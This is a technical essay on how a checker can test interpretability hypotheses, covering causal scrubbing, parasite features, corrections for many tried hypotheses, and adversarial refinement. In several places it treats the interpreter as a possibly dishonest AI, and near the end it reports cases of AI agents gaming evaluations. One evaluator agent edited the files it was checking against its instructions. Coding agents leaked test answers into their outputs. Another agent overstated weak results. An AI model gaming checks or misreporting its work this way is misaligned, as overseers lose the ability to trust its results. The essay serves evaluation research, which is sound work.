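Makelov and colleagues expect such combinations to be common in multilayer perceptrons, because many directions in a multilayer perceptron's hidden layer have no effect on its output. In GPT-2 small, they found a direction that seemed to carry the position of the names in a sentence. The direction was in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit Wang and colleagues had traced for the task. They found it implausible that the layer really contains two representations of the feature that normally cancel each other, because their results suggest that nearly every such layer between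 two communicating components would then need a similar pair.

They didn't conclude that the whole approach was useless. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's components read from and add to. This direction held up when they examined the mechanism around it.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the argument in a 2024 reply. According to *Parasite Features*, they argued that using directions the later layers ignore does not in itself make an intervention wrong, because a genuine representation may partly overlap with those directions. Suppose a network writes a feature to both coordinates, so that A is (10, 10) and B is (−10, −10), but later layers read only the second. The natural direction for a swap is again the diagonal, and later layers again ignore half of it, but this time the network does use the feature.

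Wu and colleagues seem right that the overlap alone doesn't prove anything, but a checker can tell the two cases apart by removing the disconnected part of the direction and swapping only along what remains. In the genuine case, the second coordinate of B changes from −10 to 10 and the output still changes, while in the illusion the coordinate stays at 0 and the output doesn't change. This test doesn't rely on the interpreter, because the checker can calculate from the weights which directions have no effect on a multilayer perceptron's output.

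Parasite features need a broader version of the test. The model uses the direction that separates men from women to choose between "he" and "she", so that direction isn't disconnected. The checker therefore has to identify the direction the map reads and the direction it uses to steer the output, then swap only along the steering direction. In the example with verbs, the coordinate along the steering direction is −3 in both sentences, so the swap has no effect.

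### What carries over to causal scrubbing

All of these experiments used interchange interventions, which are supposed to change the output. The swaps in causal scrubbing are supposed to preserve performance, and they extend to everything the hypothesis treats as unimportant.

Causal scrubbing allows alignment maps of any complexity, because applying a map and then its inverse leaves every activation unchanged. But the result on untrained models would be easy to notice. An untrained model does no better than its shuffled baseline, so there is no performance to recover. A map that supplied the right answers would make the scrubbed model perform far better than the original.

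Causal scrubbing would also reject the claim about gender and verbs. Suppose the hypothesis treats everything except the gender coordinate as unimportant. If half the sentences are about women, a quarter of the scrubbed activations will combine a woman's gender coordinate with the rest of a man's activation. In these cases the model will write "are" instead of its original "is", and an interchange test would count each case as a success.

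It is less clear what happens when the network solves the task by another route. Suppose we extend the dormant-direction example so that the real signal bypasses the layer, with a value of 5 for "yes" and −5 for "no". The network adds this signal to the dormant coordinate and answers according to the sign of the total. The disconnected coordinate is again 10 for "yes" and −10 for "no". The false hypothesis is that the diagonal carries the answer and that everything else, including the bypass, is unimportant.

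| Test | Outputs as required | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange interventions along the diagonal | 100% | Not applicable |
| Scrubbing, with the rest of the layer and the bypass from one random input | 100% | 100% |
| Scrubbing, with the rest of the layer and the bypass from separate inputs | 75% | 50% |
| Scrubbing, with both coordinates of the layer kept together | 50% | 0% |

The false hypothesis passes in the second row because scrubbing there is the same operation as an interchange intervention. Both operations insert the diagonal coordinate from an input with the right answer into the activations of a random input. If the random input has the opposite answer, the dormant coordinate moves by 10 in the right direction, which is enough to outweigh the bypass.

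With separate inputs, the dormant coordinate no longer corrects for the bypass's actual value, and the score drops to 50%. The default rule samples together whatever feeds the same node, so the interpreter can get the higher score by drawing the graph with both the rest of the layer and the bypass feeding the final sum. If the interpretation gives the layer its own node, the two feed different nodes and the score is 50%.

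In the last row, the hypothesis matches the whole plane to the answer, and scrubbing replaces both coordinates together. The dormant coordinate stays at 0, as it does in normal operation, and the answer depends entirely on a random bypass. Causal scrubbing can therefore reject a subspace that suffices to control the network but that the network doesn't need.

The carry feature would probably pass an ordinary scrubbing test. The hypothesised algorithm also tracks the answer's units digit and the sum of the tens, which are 1 and 8 for both 27 + 64 and 21 + 60. Scrubbing 27 + 64 could therefore combine the carry coordinate from another sum that has a carry with the rest of the activation from 21 + 60. The part from 21 + 60 would lead the model to answer 81, but the parasite would add ten and produce the correct answer, 91. Causal scrubbing does not automatically prevent this, so the checker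 would have to keep both coordinates of the plane together, as in the last row of the table.

### Which restrictions help

The checker can limit rewrites of the graph to a short list of operations, such as copying nodes, merging them, expanding formulas exactly and splitting activations along fixed directions. A program can apply these to the original network, so the checker doesn't have to accept a graph from the interpreter. This rules out lookup tables and substitute algorithms. But splitting an activation along a chosen direction is already a simple alignment map, so the choice of direction also needs limits.

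**Fixing the class of maps in advance** prevents an interpreter from trying a more flexible map each time a simpler one fails. A checker who had allowed only rotations would have rejected the carry feature. But rotations were no worse than the more flexible maps at finding the gender feature in GPT-2 Medium. At the best layer, both made the targeted verb form roughly 12 times more likely relative to the other form. Rotations can miss features that a network stores nonlinearly, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* gives no general rule for how much flexibility to allow. A checker who can't rely on the interpreter should probably accept that some true explanations will fail.

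**A penalty for complexity** would help somewhat. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the name task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later, and the accuracy of rotations roughly followed the model's own. So a simple map that fits is better evidence than a complicated one. But the penalty would hardly affect parasite features, because the map that found the carry adds only three adjustable numbers to a rotation. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to weigh complexity against accuracy. They had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read features from activations, and never settled it.

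**Removing the feature** is a useful check of whether the network needs it, but the result depends on what the checker removes. In the example with the bypass, replacing only the diagonal coordinate with its value from a random input makes half the answers wrong, so the false feature looks necessary. Replacing both coordinates with their values from the same random input changes nothing. The checker should therefore remove the whole plane and compare the damage with that from removing random planes. Little damage casts doubt on the feature but doesn't refute it, because the network may have a backup.

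**Testing on new material** works against maps that have memorised their training data, such as the ones that failed on unfamiliar names, but not against parasites. In a further experiment, *Parasite Features* trained a map to make a review's topic (entertainment or food) control whether Llama judged the review positive or negative. On words the map had not seen in training, a swap still made the targeted judgement 37 times more likely relative to the other one.

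**Repeating the search on a random network** would have exposed the eight-layer maps immediately. It would probably miss parasite features, since an untrained network is unlikely to have a direction that makes verbs plural or adds ten to a sum. A better control for these is to keep the trained network and search for an absurd effect, as the researchers did when they made the carry change the answer by seven. The search for the carry took about 95 minutes per layer on one graphics processor, so testing all nine wrong numbers at one layer would take about 14 hours.

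A checker can run this control without knowing how the interpreter found the map, because it measures what the whole class of maps can do. If the search succeeds on absurd targets, a high score using a map from that class is weak evidence for any hypothesis. If the search fails, the class may still be too flexible, since an interpreter with more computing power or a better search method might have succeeded.

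## Accounting for hypotheses that were tried and dropped

A score means less if the interpreter tried many hypotheses and submitted the best one. Suppose the checker tests a hypothesis on 100 inputs and accepts it if the scrubbed network gives the right answer on at least 90 of them. If the scrubbed network for a false hypothesis is right 80% of the time on average, the hypothesis will pass by luck about once in 176 attempts. On another 100 inputs, the same network would probably get only about 80 right.

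Hypotheses about the same network usually share parts, so their results aren't independent, and finding one that passes by luck may take more attempts than if they were. But an interpreter with enough computing power can make up for that by trying more hypotheses.

### How the induction score rose from 35% to 86%

Redwood Research's study of induction is an honest example of selecting hypotheses by score. The model in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* has two layers of eight attention heads each, and two heads in the second layer perform induction. Each compares a query, computed at the current word, with keys computed at earlier words, then copies information, called values, from the words that match. A hypothesis specifies what the queries, keys and values depend on.

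Running the two induction heads on unrelated text raises the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The score is the share of this 0.053 increase that a hypothesis avoids, so it isn't comparable with scores that use shuffled labels as the baseline.

| Version | Main change | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | None | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Edit 1 | Include the average effect of all the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
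| Edit 2 | Let queries and keys depend on the last three words | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Edit 3 | Leave several first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Edit 4 | Replace edit 3 with a specific claim about three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The team scored every version on the same inputs, with the same replacement text for each input. This made the comparisons less noisy, but the 86% was measured on the same data that guided the edits. A fifth edit raised the score to 89% with a rule about when one head behaves unusually, such as after "a" or "an". The team found this rule by looking at cases where the head behaved unusually, and called it "clearly somewhat wrong".

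Luck probably explains little of the rise, because the rise is very large and the team had reasons for the edits besides the score. For example, attention patterns showed that some first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current word. The team also gave up the 91% version, despite its higher score, because it contained fewer claims.

Still, a reader can't tell how many hypotheses the team tried. The post describes six, but it also mentions tests of other word positions for the queries and keys, and exploratory work it doesn't describe in detail. Choosing one or more of the last three positions for the queries, and one or more for the keys, already gives 7 × 7 = 49 candidates.

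### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted how many explanations can fit a single network. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Readings that differed only trivially, such as by swapping 0 and 1, counted as one.

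They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could represent the steps of each. They found 159 perfect matches under interchange interventions, with at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The counts are too low because the search left out the largest circuits and any gate spread over several neurons.

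Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations than those trained on one, at least up to four gates. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

Causal scrubbing uses different criteria and would presumably reject some of these explanations, but it could not tell many of the others apart. Two bits give only four possible inputs, which can be divided into groups in only 15 ways, so many of the explanations must permit exactly the same swaps.

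If only one of the 45,543 readings that pass is correct, an interpreter who picks at random has a 1 in 45,543 chance of being right. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one. They suggest that having several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control the network. That seems right, but it doesn't help a checker who needs to know which mechanism the network uses.

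### How much fresh data is enough?

The usual remedy for lucky scores is to test the winner on inputs that played no part in the search. Suppose each input gets a score from 0 to 1, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the checker draws n inputs independently. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average score differs from its true value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For M hypotheses, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most M times as large, which is known as a union bound. To keep that chance below δ, the checker needs

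n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

For a million hypotheses, a margin of 0.01 and 99% confidence, this is ln(200,000,000) / 0.0002, or about 96,000 inputs.

| Hypotheses tried | Inputs for a margin of 0.05 | Inputs for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 26,500 |
| 1,000 | 2,400 | 61,000 |
| 1 million | 3,800 | 96,000 |
| 1 trillion | 6,600 | 165,000 |

Searching through a million hypotheses instead of one multiplies the data requirement by only 3.6, because the number of hypotheses, M, is inside a logarithm. Ruling out luck therefore takes fairly little extra data, even when the interpreter is a fast AI system.

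If the checker doesn't know M, the best solution is to draw the inputs after the interpreter has committed to a single hypothesis. M is then 1, however many hypotheses the interpreter tried in private, and 26,500 inputs are enough. If the interpreter has already seen the inputs, the checker can set M to the number of hypotheses the interpreter could have written down. A description 1,000 bits long allows 2^1,000 hypotheses, which would require about 3.5 million inputs.

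When the interpreter can resubmit, the number of inputs needed depends on how much the checker reveals about each failure. If the checker reports only "fail" until something passes, a hundred attempts count as 100 hypotheses, and about 50,000 inputs are enough. But if it reports each score to the nearest percentage point, the next hypothesis can depend on all the earlier scores, and the same formula gives about 2.3 million inputs. That figure is a worst case, but it's a good reason to say as little as possible about why a hypothesis failed, or to use new inputs each time.

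The formula doesn't apply directly to loss recovered, because a language model's loss has no upper limit and dividing by the gap between the two reference losses can magnify a small error. In the induction study this gap was 0.053, so an error of 0.01 in the scrubbed loss would change the score by about 19 percentage points. The checker can cap the loss on each input to give it an upper limit, and choose a smaller margin to allow for the magnified error.

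### What fresh data can't fix

A false hypothesis can also pass because its true average scrubbed loss is good enough. In the earlier XOR example, where the hypothesis names the wrong bit, that average equals the intact loss, so collecting more data only confirms that the two match.

Searching makes the problem worse because discarding every hypothesis that fails leaves the true ones and the false ones that the test can't detect. Suppose a million candidates include one true explanation and 100 false ones that would pass even with unlimited data. Fresh data can remove every candidate that passed by luck, but a survivor picked at random will still be false 100 times out of 101. To do better, the checker needs a test that the false ones fail, such as one with a better metric or a wider range of inputs.

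### Repeating the whole search where there is nothing to find

A checker can estimate how much a search contributes to a score by running the same search on data in which any success must be spurious. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* for a method that selects attention heads. They studied how the answer of the language model Pythia-410M depends on how often two symbols occur in the prompt. Their method ranks all 384 heads, tests the top 192 individually, keeps 48, and then builds a set of up to 12 by repeatedly adding whichever head helps most.

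For the control, they took matched pairs of prompts, one with a high count and one with a low count, and randomly swapped the labels "high" and "low" within each pair. They repeated the whole procedure on the swapped labels, including the ranking and the choice of when to stop. None of 99 such runs did as well as the real one. The p-value is therefore (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01, the lowest that 99 runs can give. The chance that a run on swapped labels would match the real result could be as high as 3.7%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

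This is good evidence that the search alone didn't produce the result, but it covers only one of the four ways of ordering the symbols. Each of the other three gave only one prompt per count, so there weren't enough distinct pairs to swap. The researchers also note that the result doesn't show the selected heads are the only mechanism.

Other fields use similar controls. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026), a climate study, repeated its search on 100 datasets that paired early signs with outcomes from the wrong winters. The average number of relationships found in these datasets is an estimate of how many of those found in the real data are spurious. If a search finds 20 relationships in the real data and an average of five in the mismatched data, about a quarter of the 20 are probably spurious.

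Repeating only the last step takes less computation but can miss the effect of selection. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding neurons that respond to particular behaviours, chooses a time delay on the real data and keeps it for the shuffled data. Its p-values therefore don't account for the choice of delay, as the paper acknowledges. To see whether this mattered, the researchers ran the full procedure on recordings with no real link between neurons and behaviour. It found at most 0.60 false positives per 1,000 pairs overall, below the target of 1, although the rate exceeded the target for some kinds of behaviour.

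For causal scrubbing, the checker could pair each input's activations with the description of a different input, then ask the interpreter to search for features again. The features would be unrelated to the activations but would divide the inputs into groups of the same sizes as before. A feature with a different value for every input would score 100% in both searches, which would show that its score is uninformative. Shuffling the correct labels wouldn't work, because the intact network would then do no better than its baseline and loss recovered would be undefined.

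This control still wouldn't catch every false hypothesis. In the sum example, where the network's constant error hides the effect of the last number, the false hypothesis scores 100% on the real data and would score about 0% on mismatched data, so it would look like a genuine discovery.

Repeating the search is also slow. Doing it 99 times for a carry feature in Llama would take about six and a half days per layer. The method also depends on the interpreter making the same effort each time. An AI system that noticed the mismatched data could deliberately search badly, which would make its real result look more impressive. The checker should therefore run the search program itself instead of asking the interpreter to try again.

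### Comparing one circuit with random circuits

Earlier tests took less account of selection. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, from 2024, applied three strict tests to six published circuits:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
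- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one that the tester has added.

Two circuits that researchers built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of the four circuits found in trained models, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and the circuits for names and for years failed all three.

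The minimality test corrects for the number of connections it examines, but not for the number of circuits that researchers considered before publishing one. The paper's more flexible tests compare a circuit with random circuits, which nobody selected for their performance. Comparing it with the best circuit from an equally thorough search would be fairer.

A circuit also passes the equivalence test unless the data show a clear difference, so an interpreter who can choose the sample size can make passing easier by using a small sample.

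### What to commit to before seeing scores

The choice of how to replace activations, like the choice of metric and pass mark, can give the interpreter several chances to pass. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a circuit for refusing harmful requests that recovers 85% of the effect with one replacement method. With a harsher kind of ablation, the same circuit pushes the model towards complying. An interpreter who could choose between the two after seeing the results could easily report a success.

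Before anyone computes a score, the checker should therefore also fix:

- how many hypotheses the interpreter may submit, and whether it may revise one that fails
- how much the interpreter will learn from a failure
- how to replace activations, and which ones to sample together
- how many fresh inputs to draw and from where, with the inputs themselves kept secret until the interpreter has submitted

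The interpreter should give the checker the hypothesis in a form that can be run without further choices, along with the search program and a log of earlier attempts and their scores. The log helps readers if the interpreter is honest, but a dishonest interpreter can leave out attempts, so the checker shouldn't rely on the log to decide how many hypotheses to allow for.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of how training affects a language model's abilities, shows how such commitments can work. The study predicted that performance on three tasks would stay within five points of the original. Two tasks fell outside that range, and the paper reports the prediction as false. A pilot run had also shown an apparent collapse on one task, caused by a scoring error. The researchers corrected the scoring rule and froze it before the main run. The paper also lists three hypotheses that they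 abandoned while designing the study. Researchers can still change their minds under such a plan, provided that they do so before the final data and say what they changed.

### What AI interpreters have done so far

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on each component of a known circuit, describes what that component does, and then groups components with similar functions. Across six tasks, its explanations matched human researchers' published explanations fairly well.

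Some of this success may not have come from the experiments. When asked directly, Claude could list the components of the circuit for completing names and their functions, but it never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task. For some other tasks, it could guess a plausible explanation without running any experiments. Scrambling the experimental results eventually made its answers on the name task much worse, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. But if a checker asks such a system how many hypotheses it considered, the answer may leave out the one it already knew.

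Haklay and colleagues also report how much results varied between runs. They measured the quality of a grouping by swapping weights between attention heads, since heads with the same function should be interchangeable. On a task about acronyms, the system's groupings scored −0.02 on average, compared with 0.16 for the human experts' grouping. The system's best grouping scored 0.30. A reader shown only that score would conclude that the system outperforms experts, even though it does much worse on average.

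The highest-scoring grouping may still be a good one. On this task, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts, and the researchers suggest using the measure to choose between runs. This is reasonable as long as the user then evaluates the chosen grouping on something else.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. Their AI evaluator, MechEvalAgent, reads the plan and report and reruns the code. In 23.3% of cases, the code didn't match the plan. In one case, an AI agent reported that its results "strongly" supported a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

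Another agent evaluated its circuit on only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this. The full dataset gave a better result, a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.66, so carelessness seems a more likely explanation than cherry-picking. An undisclosed choice isn't proof of an attempt to inflate the score, but the checker needs to know about it either way.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had identified, and 51 that they had missed. But in early runs, to justify a pass, it sometimes edited the files it was evaluating, against its instructions. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes. A checker who delegates the test to an AI system should do the same.

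*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of AI systems gaming an interpretability score. The researchers asked coding agents to design predictors that estimate numbers from tables of data and that a language model can easily understand. They tested understanding by giving the language model only a printed description of each predictor and asking questions about its behaviour. The agents could see 43 of these tests and repeatedly revised their designs to score better, while the researchers kept another 157 hidden.

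Some designs did well on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones. The researchers found that these designs often printed the answers to the visible questions in their descriptions, even though the agents had been instructed not to do this. The problem was most prominent in runs with OpenAI's Codex at its highest effort setting. Most designs did generalise, and the visible and hidden scores had a correlation of 0.65 once the researchers had excluded the suspicious designs.

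Hidden tests caught cheating by memorising answers, much as fresh data exposes results that were due to luck. But memorising is a crude strategy that fails as soon as the questions change, unlike submitting a false hypothesis that passes on average.

No research paper seems to report an experiment that searches for the hypotheses with the best causal scrubbing scores and then counts how many are false, though someone may have run one without publishing it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) offers indirect evidence that causal scrubbing is a demanding test for sincere explanations. It reports that even one of the method's two requirements was much harder to meet than a test that sets activations to their averages, and that the paper's circuits didn't fully meet the standard. This is little evidence of how many false explanations a determined search would find.

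## Letting an adversary refine the hypothesis

Fresh data removes false hypotheses that passed by luck, but not those whose true average score is good enough to pass. Redwood Research proposed a different remedy for these, which it credited mostly to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The checker lets an adversary, either a person or an AI system, add detail to the interpreter's hypothesis. If an addition changes the score considerably, the interpreter has left out something that matters, and this counts against the hypothesis.

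This approach is attractive because the checker doesn't have to search for the flaw, which may take a long time. Once the adversary proposes a damaging addition, the checker can confirm it with a single scrubbing run.

### Arguments that someone else can overturn

Scrubbing treats parts of a network as unrelated unless the hypothesis connects them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies the same kind of reasoning in mathematics. Near a large number N, about one whole number in ln N is prime. If we know nothing about how x and x + 2 are related, we might guess that both are prime in about one case in (ln N)². The same reasoning gives the same guess for x and x + 1, until somebody points out that one of them must be even, which lowers the guess to practically zero.

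The researchers wanted a program that could combine arguments like these from several people into one estimate. If Alice gives a reason to expect a high value and Bob gives a reason to expect a low one, the program should take account of both. A proof checker doesn't need this ability, because one valid proof is enough to establish a claim. In causal scrubbing, the interpreter's hypothesis is like Alice's argument and the adversary's addition is like Bob's.

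### Joining two hypotheses

Redwood Research called the combination of two hypotheses their join and defined it in two ways.

- In terms of swaps, each hypothesis is a rule about which activations may replace which. The join permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it.
- In terms of graphs, the checker adds nodes that do nothing until both hypotheses have the same shape and every node in the network has exactly one counterpart in each interpretation. Each node of the joined interpretation then holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis.

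If the interpreter thinks a node represents color and the adversary thinks it represents shape, the joined node represents both. An activation from a red square can then replace an activation from another red square, but not one from a red circle.

In the earlier XOR example, the network returns the first bit and the interpreter claims that it returns the second. The interpreter's hypothesis lets 00 and 10 replace each other, and likewise 01 and 11. Suppose the adversary claims that the node represents whether both bits are 1. The joined node has the same pair of values for 00 and 10 but different pairs for 01 and 11, so only the swaps between 01 and 11 are newly forbidden.

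| Input | Intact loss | Loss under the interpreter's hypothesis | Loss under the join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The adversary has raised the loss from 0.5 to 0.75, which exposes the false hypothesis. It can't raise the loss for the true hypothesis, that the network returns the first bit. Every swap that hypothesis permits leaves the output unchanged, so the loss stays at 0.5 whichever swaps a refinement forbids.

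The adversary's claim is also false, because the network doesn't check whether both bits are 1. But the adversary only has to show that the score depends on something the interpreter left out.

The checker can refine a hypothesis with a single node, like this one, without a clever adversary. The checker can compute how scrubbing changes the loss in each group of interchangeable inputs, then forbid swaps in every group where the loss fell. Hypotheses with many nodes are harder to refine because the effect of a swap at one node can depend on swaps at others.

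### Adding some of the missing detail

The same approach works on the hash game. There, a false hypothesis supplied the correct answers in HARD mode and raised the network's average from 0.25 points to 2.625. The adversary adds the mode to the hypothesis, so that an input can replace only inputs of the same mode. The network then averages 0 on HARD inputs and 0.5 on EASY ones, which brings the overall average back to 0.25.

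The interpreter could hide the original surplus by omitting a real skill worth 2.375 points in a second game, making the totals match at 2.625. To expose these offsetting mistakes, an adversary has to correct one and leave the other alone. Adding only the mode lowers the total to 0.25, and adding only the skill raises it to 5. Adding both leaves it at 2.625, so an adversary who supplied the complete explanation would seem to have changed nothing.

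The adversary can also ask for joint sampling. Redwood Research wanted either side in an adversarial setting to have this option, so it preferred separate sampling as the default. In the earlier interference example, an interpreter raised a false hypothesis's score from 50% to 100% by redrawing the graph so that the algorithm sampled two copies of the same interference separately. An adversary who asked for joint sampling would bring the score back to 50%.

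### Worst joins and worst swaps

Buck Shlegeris reached a similar idea by different reasoning in 2023. A true hypothesis should survive any subset of the permitted swaps, not just the full set, so the checker could choose the subset that makes the hypothesis look worst. In the XOR example, making half the swaps does more damage than making all of them.

Shlegeris thought that this was equivalent to letting an adversary choose a join, but the discussion that followed turned up other versions that aren't. There are at least three ways to choose the swaps:

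- **Worst join:** the adversary divides the interpreter's groups into smaller ones, and the algorithm still draws replacements at random within each.
- **Worst swap for each input:** the adversary picks the most damaging permitted replacement for every input separately.
- **Worst representative:** the adversary picks one member of each group, and its activation replaces those of all the others.

These give different results on examples from earlier sections. The table shows the highest loss that each version can produce.

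| Hypothesis | Intact | All swaps | Worst join | Worst swap for each input | Worst representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, false: returns the second bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| XOR, true: returns the first bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum plus 2, false: ignores the last number | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Detects A, false: detects B, which agrees with A 99% of the time | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
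| Sum plus 2 with interference, good: interference is unimportant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Using one representative misses the XOR mistake. If 00 stands in for both 00 and 10, the network returns 0 on both, which is right for 00 and wrong for 10. If 10 stands in for both, the network returns 1 on both, which is wrong for 00 and right for 10. The average loss is 0.5 either way, and the same is true of 01 and 11.

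The worst join exposes the false hypothesis in the XOR example but not in the sum example. In the sum example, the loss is always 2 plus the new last number minus the old one. Within any group the adversary creates, the replacements contain −1 and 1 in the same proportions as the originals, so the differences average to zero. Any join that permits replacing −1 with 1 also permits the reverse. In the XOR example, scrubbing harms one group and helps the other, so the adversary can forbid swaps only in the group that scrubbing helps.

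One participant in the 2023 discussion expected an adversarial version to catch both the XOR and sum examples, but only the version that chooses the worst swap for each input catches both. As the same participant suspected, its score is a poor measure of how wrong a hypothesis is. In the fourth row, the hypothesis substitutes one feature for another that differs from it on 1% of inputs. The worst swap always comes from that 1%, so the network gets every answer wrong, and loss recovered falls from 96% to −100%.

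Like the per-input measures, it makes the good explanation in the last row look exactly as bad as the false one in the third row.

A checker can use worst swaps to find failures, but also needs to know how common those failures are. An ordinary average over the tests won't measure this accurately if the adversary has steered them towards failures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a correction that gives less weight to tests that the steering made more common.

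Suppose one permitted swap in 1,000 changes the answer. The checker draws half the swaps at random and lets the adversary choose the other half, and the adversary picks only failures. About 50% of the tests fail. But each failure was about 500 times more likely to be drawn than under random sampling, so it gets a weight of about 0.002, which returns the weighted failure rate to 0.1%. Asiaee also gives confidence intervals that remain valid if the checker looks at the results repeatedly and stops early. These intervals are for the average over the original swaps, so they don't limit the worst case.

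### When the two sides draw the network differently

The biggest gap in Redwood Research's proposal is that the interpreter and the adversary are both allowed to rewrite the network's graph. If their graphs have different shapes, there may be no way to combine them.

This matters in the earlier sorting example, where the interpreter redraws an insertion sort as a selection sort, which begins by finding the smallest digit. The adversary wants to point out that part of the real network puts the first two digits in order. But the interpreter's graph has no node for that step, and the adversary's graph has no node for the smallest digit. Each hypothesis scores 100% on its own graph. Adding detail to the interpreter's graph can't lower its score, because the redrawn program does work as the interpreter says.

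A checker might limit the interpreter's freedom by restricting both sides to simple operations on the original network. This would solve this case but not all others. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b. The interpreter claims that only a matters, which permits any swap that keeps a the same. The adversary claims that only a + b matters. A swap that satisfies both claims has to keep a and a + b the same, and therefore b as well. The join permits only swaps that leave the activation unchanged, so the network behaves normally and the checker learns nothing about either claim.

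Redwood Research called this "a pretty bad problem" because rewriting is so useful in practice, and noted that ARC had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it. In a later ARC paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) still treat merging arguments as an open challenge. They propose that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, and look for estimators whose errors average out over many problems. They prove that computing one natural estimator of this kind, even for products of normally distributed variables, is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. This suggests that there may be no simple general rule for combining hypotheses, though it doesn't rule out a workable method for hypotheses about neural networks.

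### How capable the adversary has to be

If the adversary finds nothing, the hypothesis may be sound or the adversary may be too weak. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of how much the adversary's effort matters. Its method splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, so that the model needs only a few of them at any point in a text. An adversary then tries to change the output by removing or weakening any combination of the pieces that the model supposedly doesn't need at that point.

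Letting an adversary choose which unneeded pieces to remove is stricter than removing them all together, which would miss pieces that cancel each other. It also rules out explanations that work as lookup tables, with a separate invented piece for each input that reproduces the right output by itself. Those pieces would interfere with one another if the adversary left some of the others on. For the same reason, the researchers expect explanations of two inputs to remain valid when combined, which is close to requiring that a join leave the output unchanged.

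The model needed an average of 205 of its nearly 10,000 active pieces at each position. Weakening the others at random raised its loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversary instead adjusted the weakening step by step to do as much damage as possible. The researchers then measured the KL divergence between the altered model's output and the original's.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
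| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, giving equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the model's vocabulary would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. A checker who stopped after 20 steps might reasonably accept these pieces, but one who continued to 320 would conclude that the supposedly unneeded ones can ruin the output. The researchers had used an adversary during training, but with only three steps at a time. When they trained against random choices alone, an adversary could make the output worse than random.

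Their adversary could weaken each piece by any amount, so it could improve its choices gradually. Adding a new feature to a causal scrubbing hypothesis is harder to do gradually, because somebody has to think of the feature. For example, the published circuit for completing names in GPT-2 seemed to fail in romantic contexts. An adversary who had never considered romance couldn't add it to the hypothesis.

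The time needed to search also favors the interpreter. Suppose a flaw appeared only when the adversary restored three particular heads of the 118 outside that circuit. At ten seconds a test, trying every group of three would take about a month, but an interpreter who planted the flaw would already know which three heads reveal it.

An adversary much weaker than the interpreter therefore offers limited protection. In the earlier example, one true explanation and 100 false ones survive any amount of fresh data. If the adversary exposes 80 of the false ones, a randomly chosen survivor is still false 20 times out of 21. The adversary would have to expose 99 to reduce that to one in two. An interpreter who could predict which flaws the adversary would miss could get false explanations through more often by submitting only those with such flaws. A checker who can't judge explanations unaided therefore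 needs an adversary about as capable as the interpreter and must be able to rely on it to look for flaws, which is also a problem for debate protocols.

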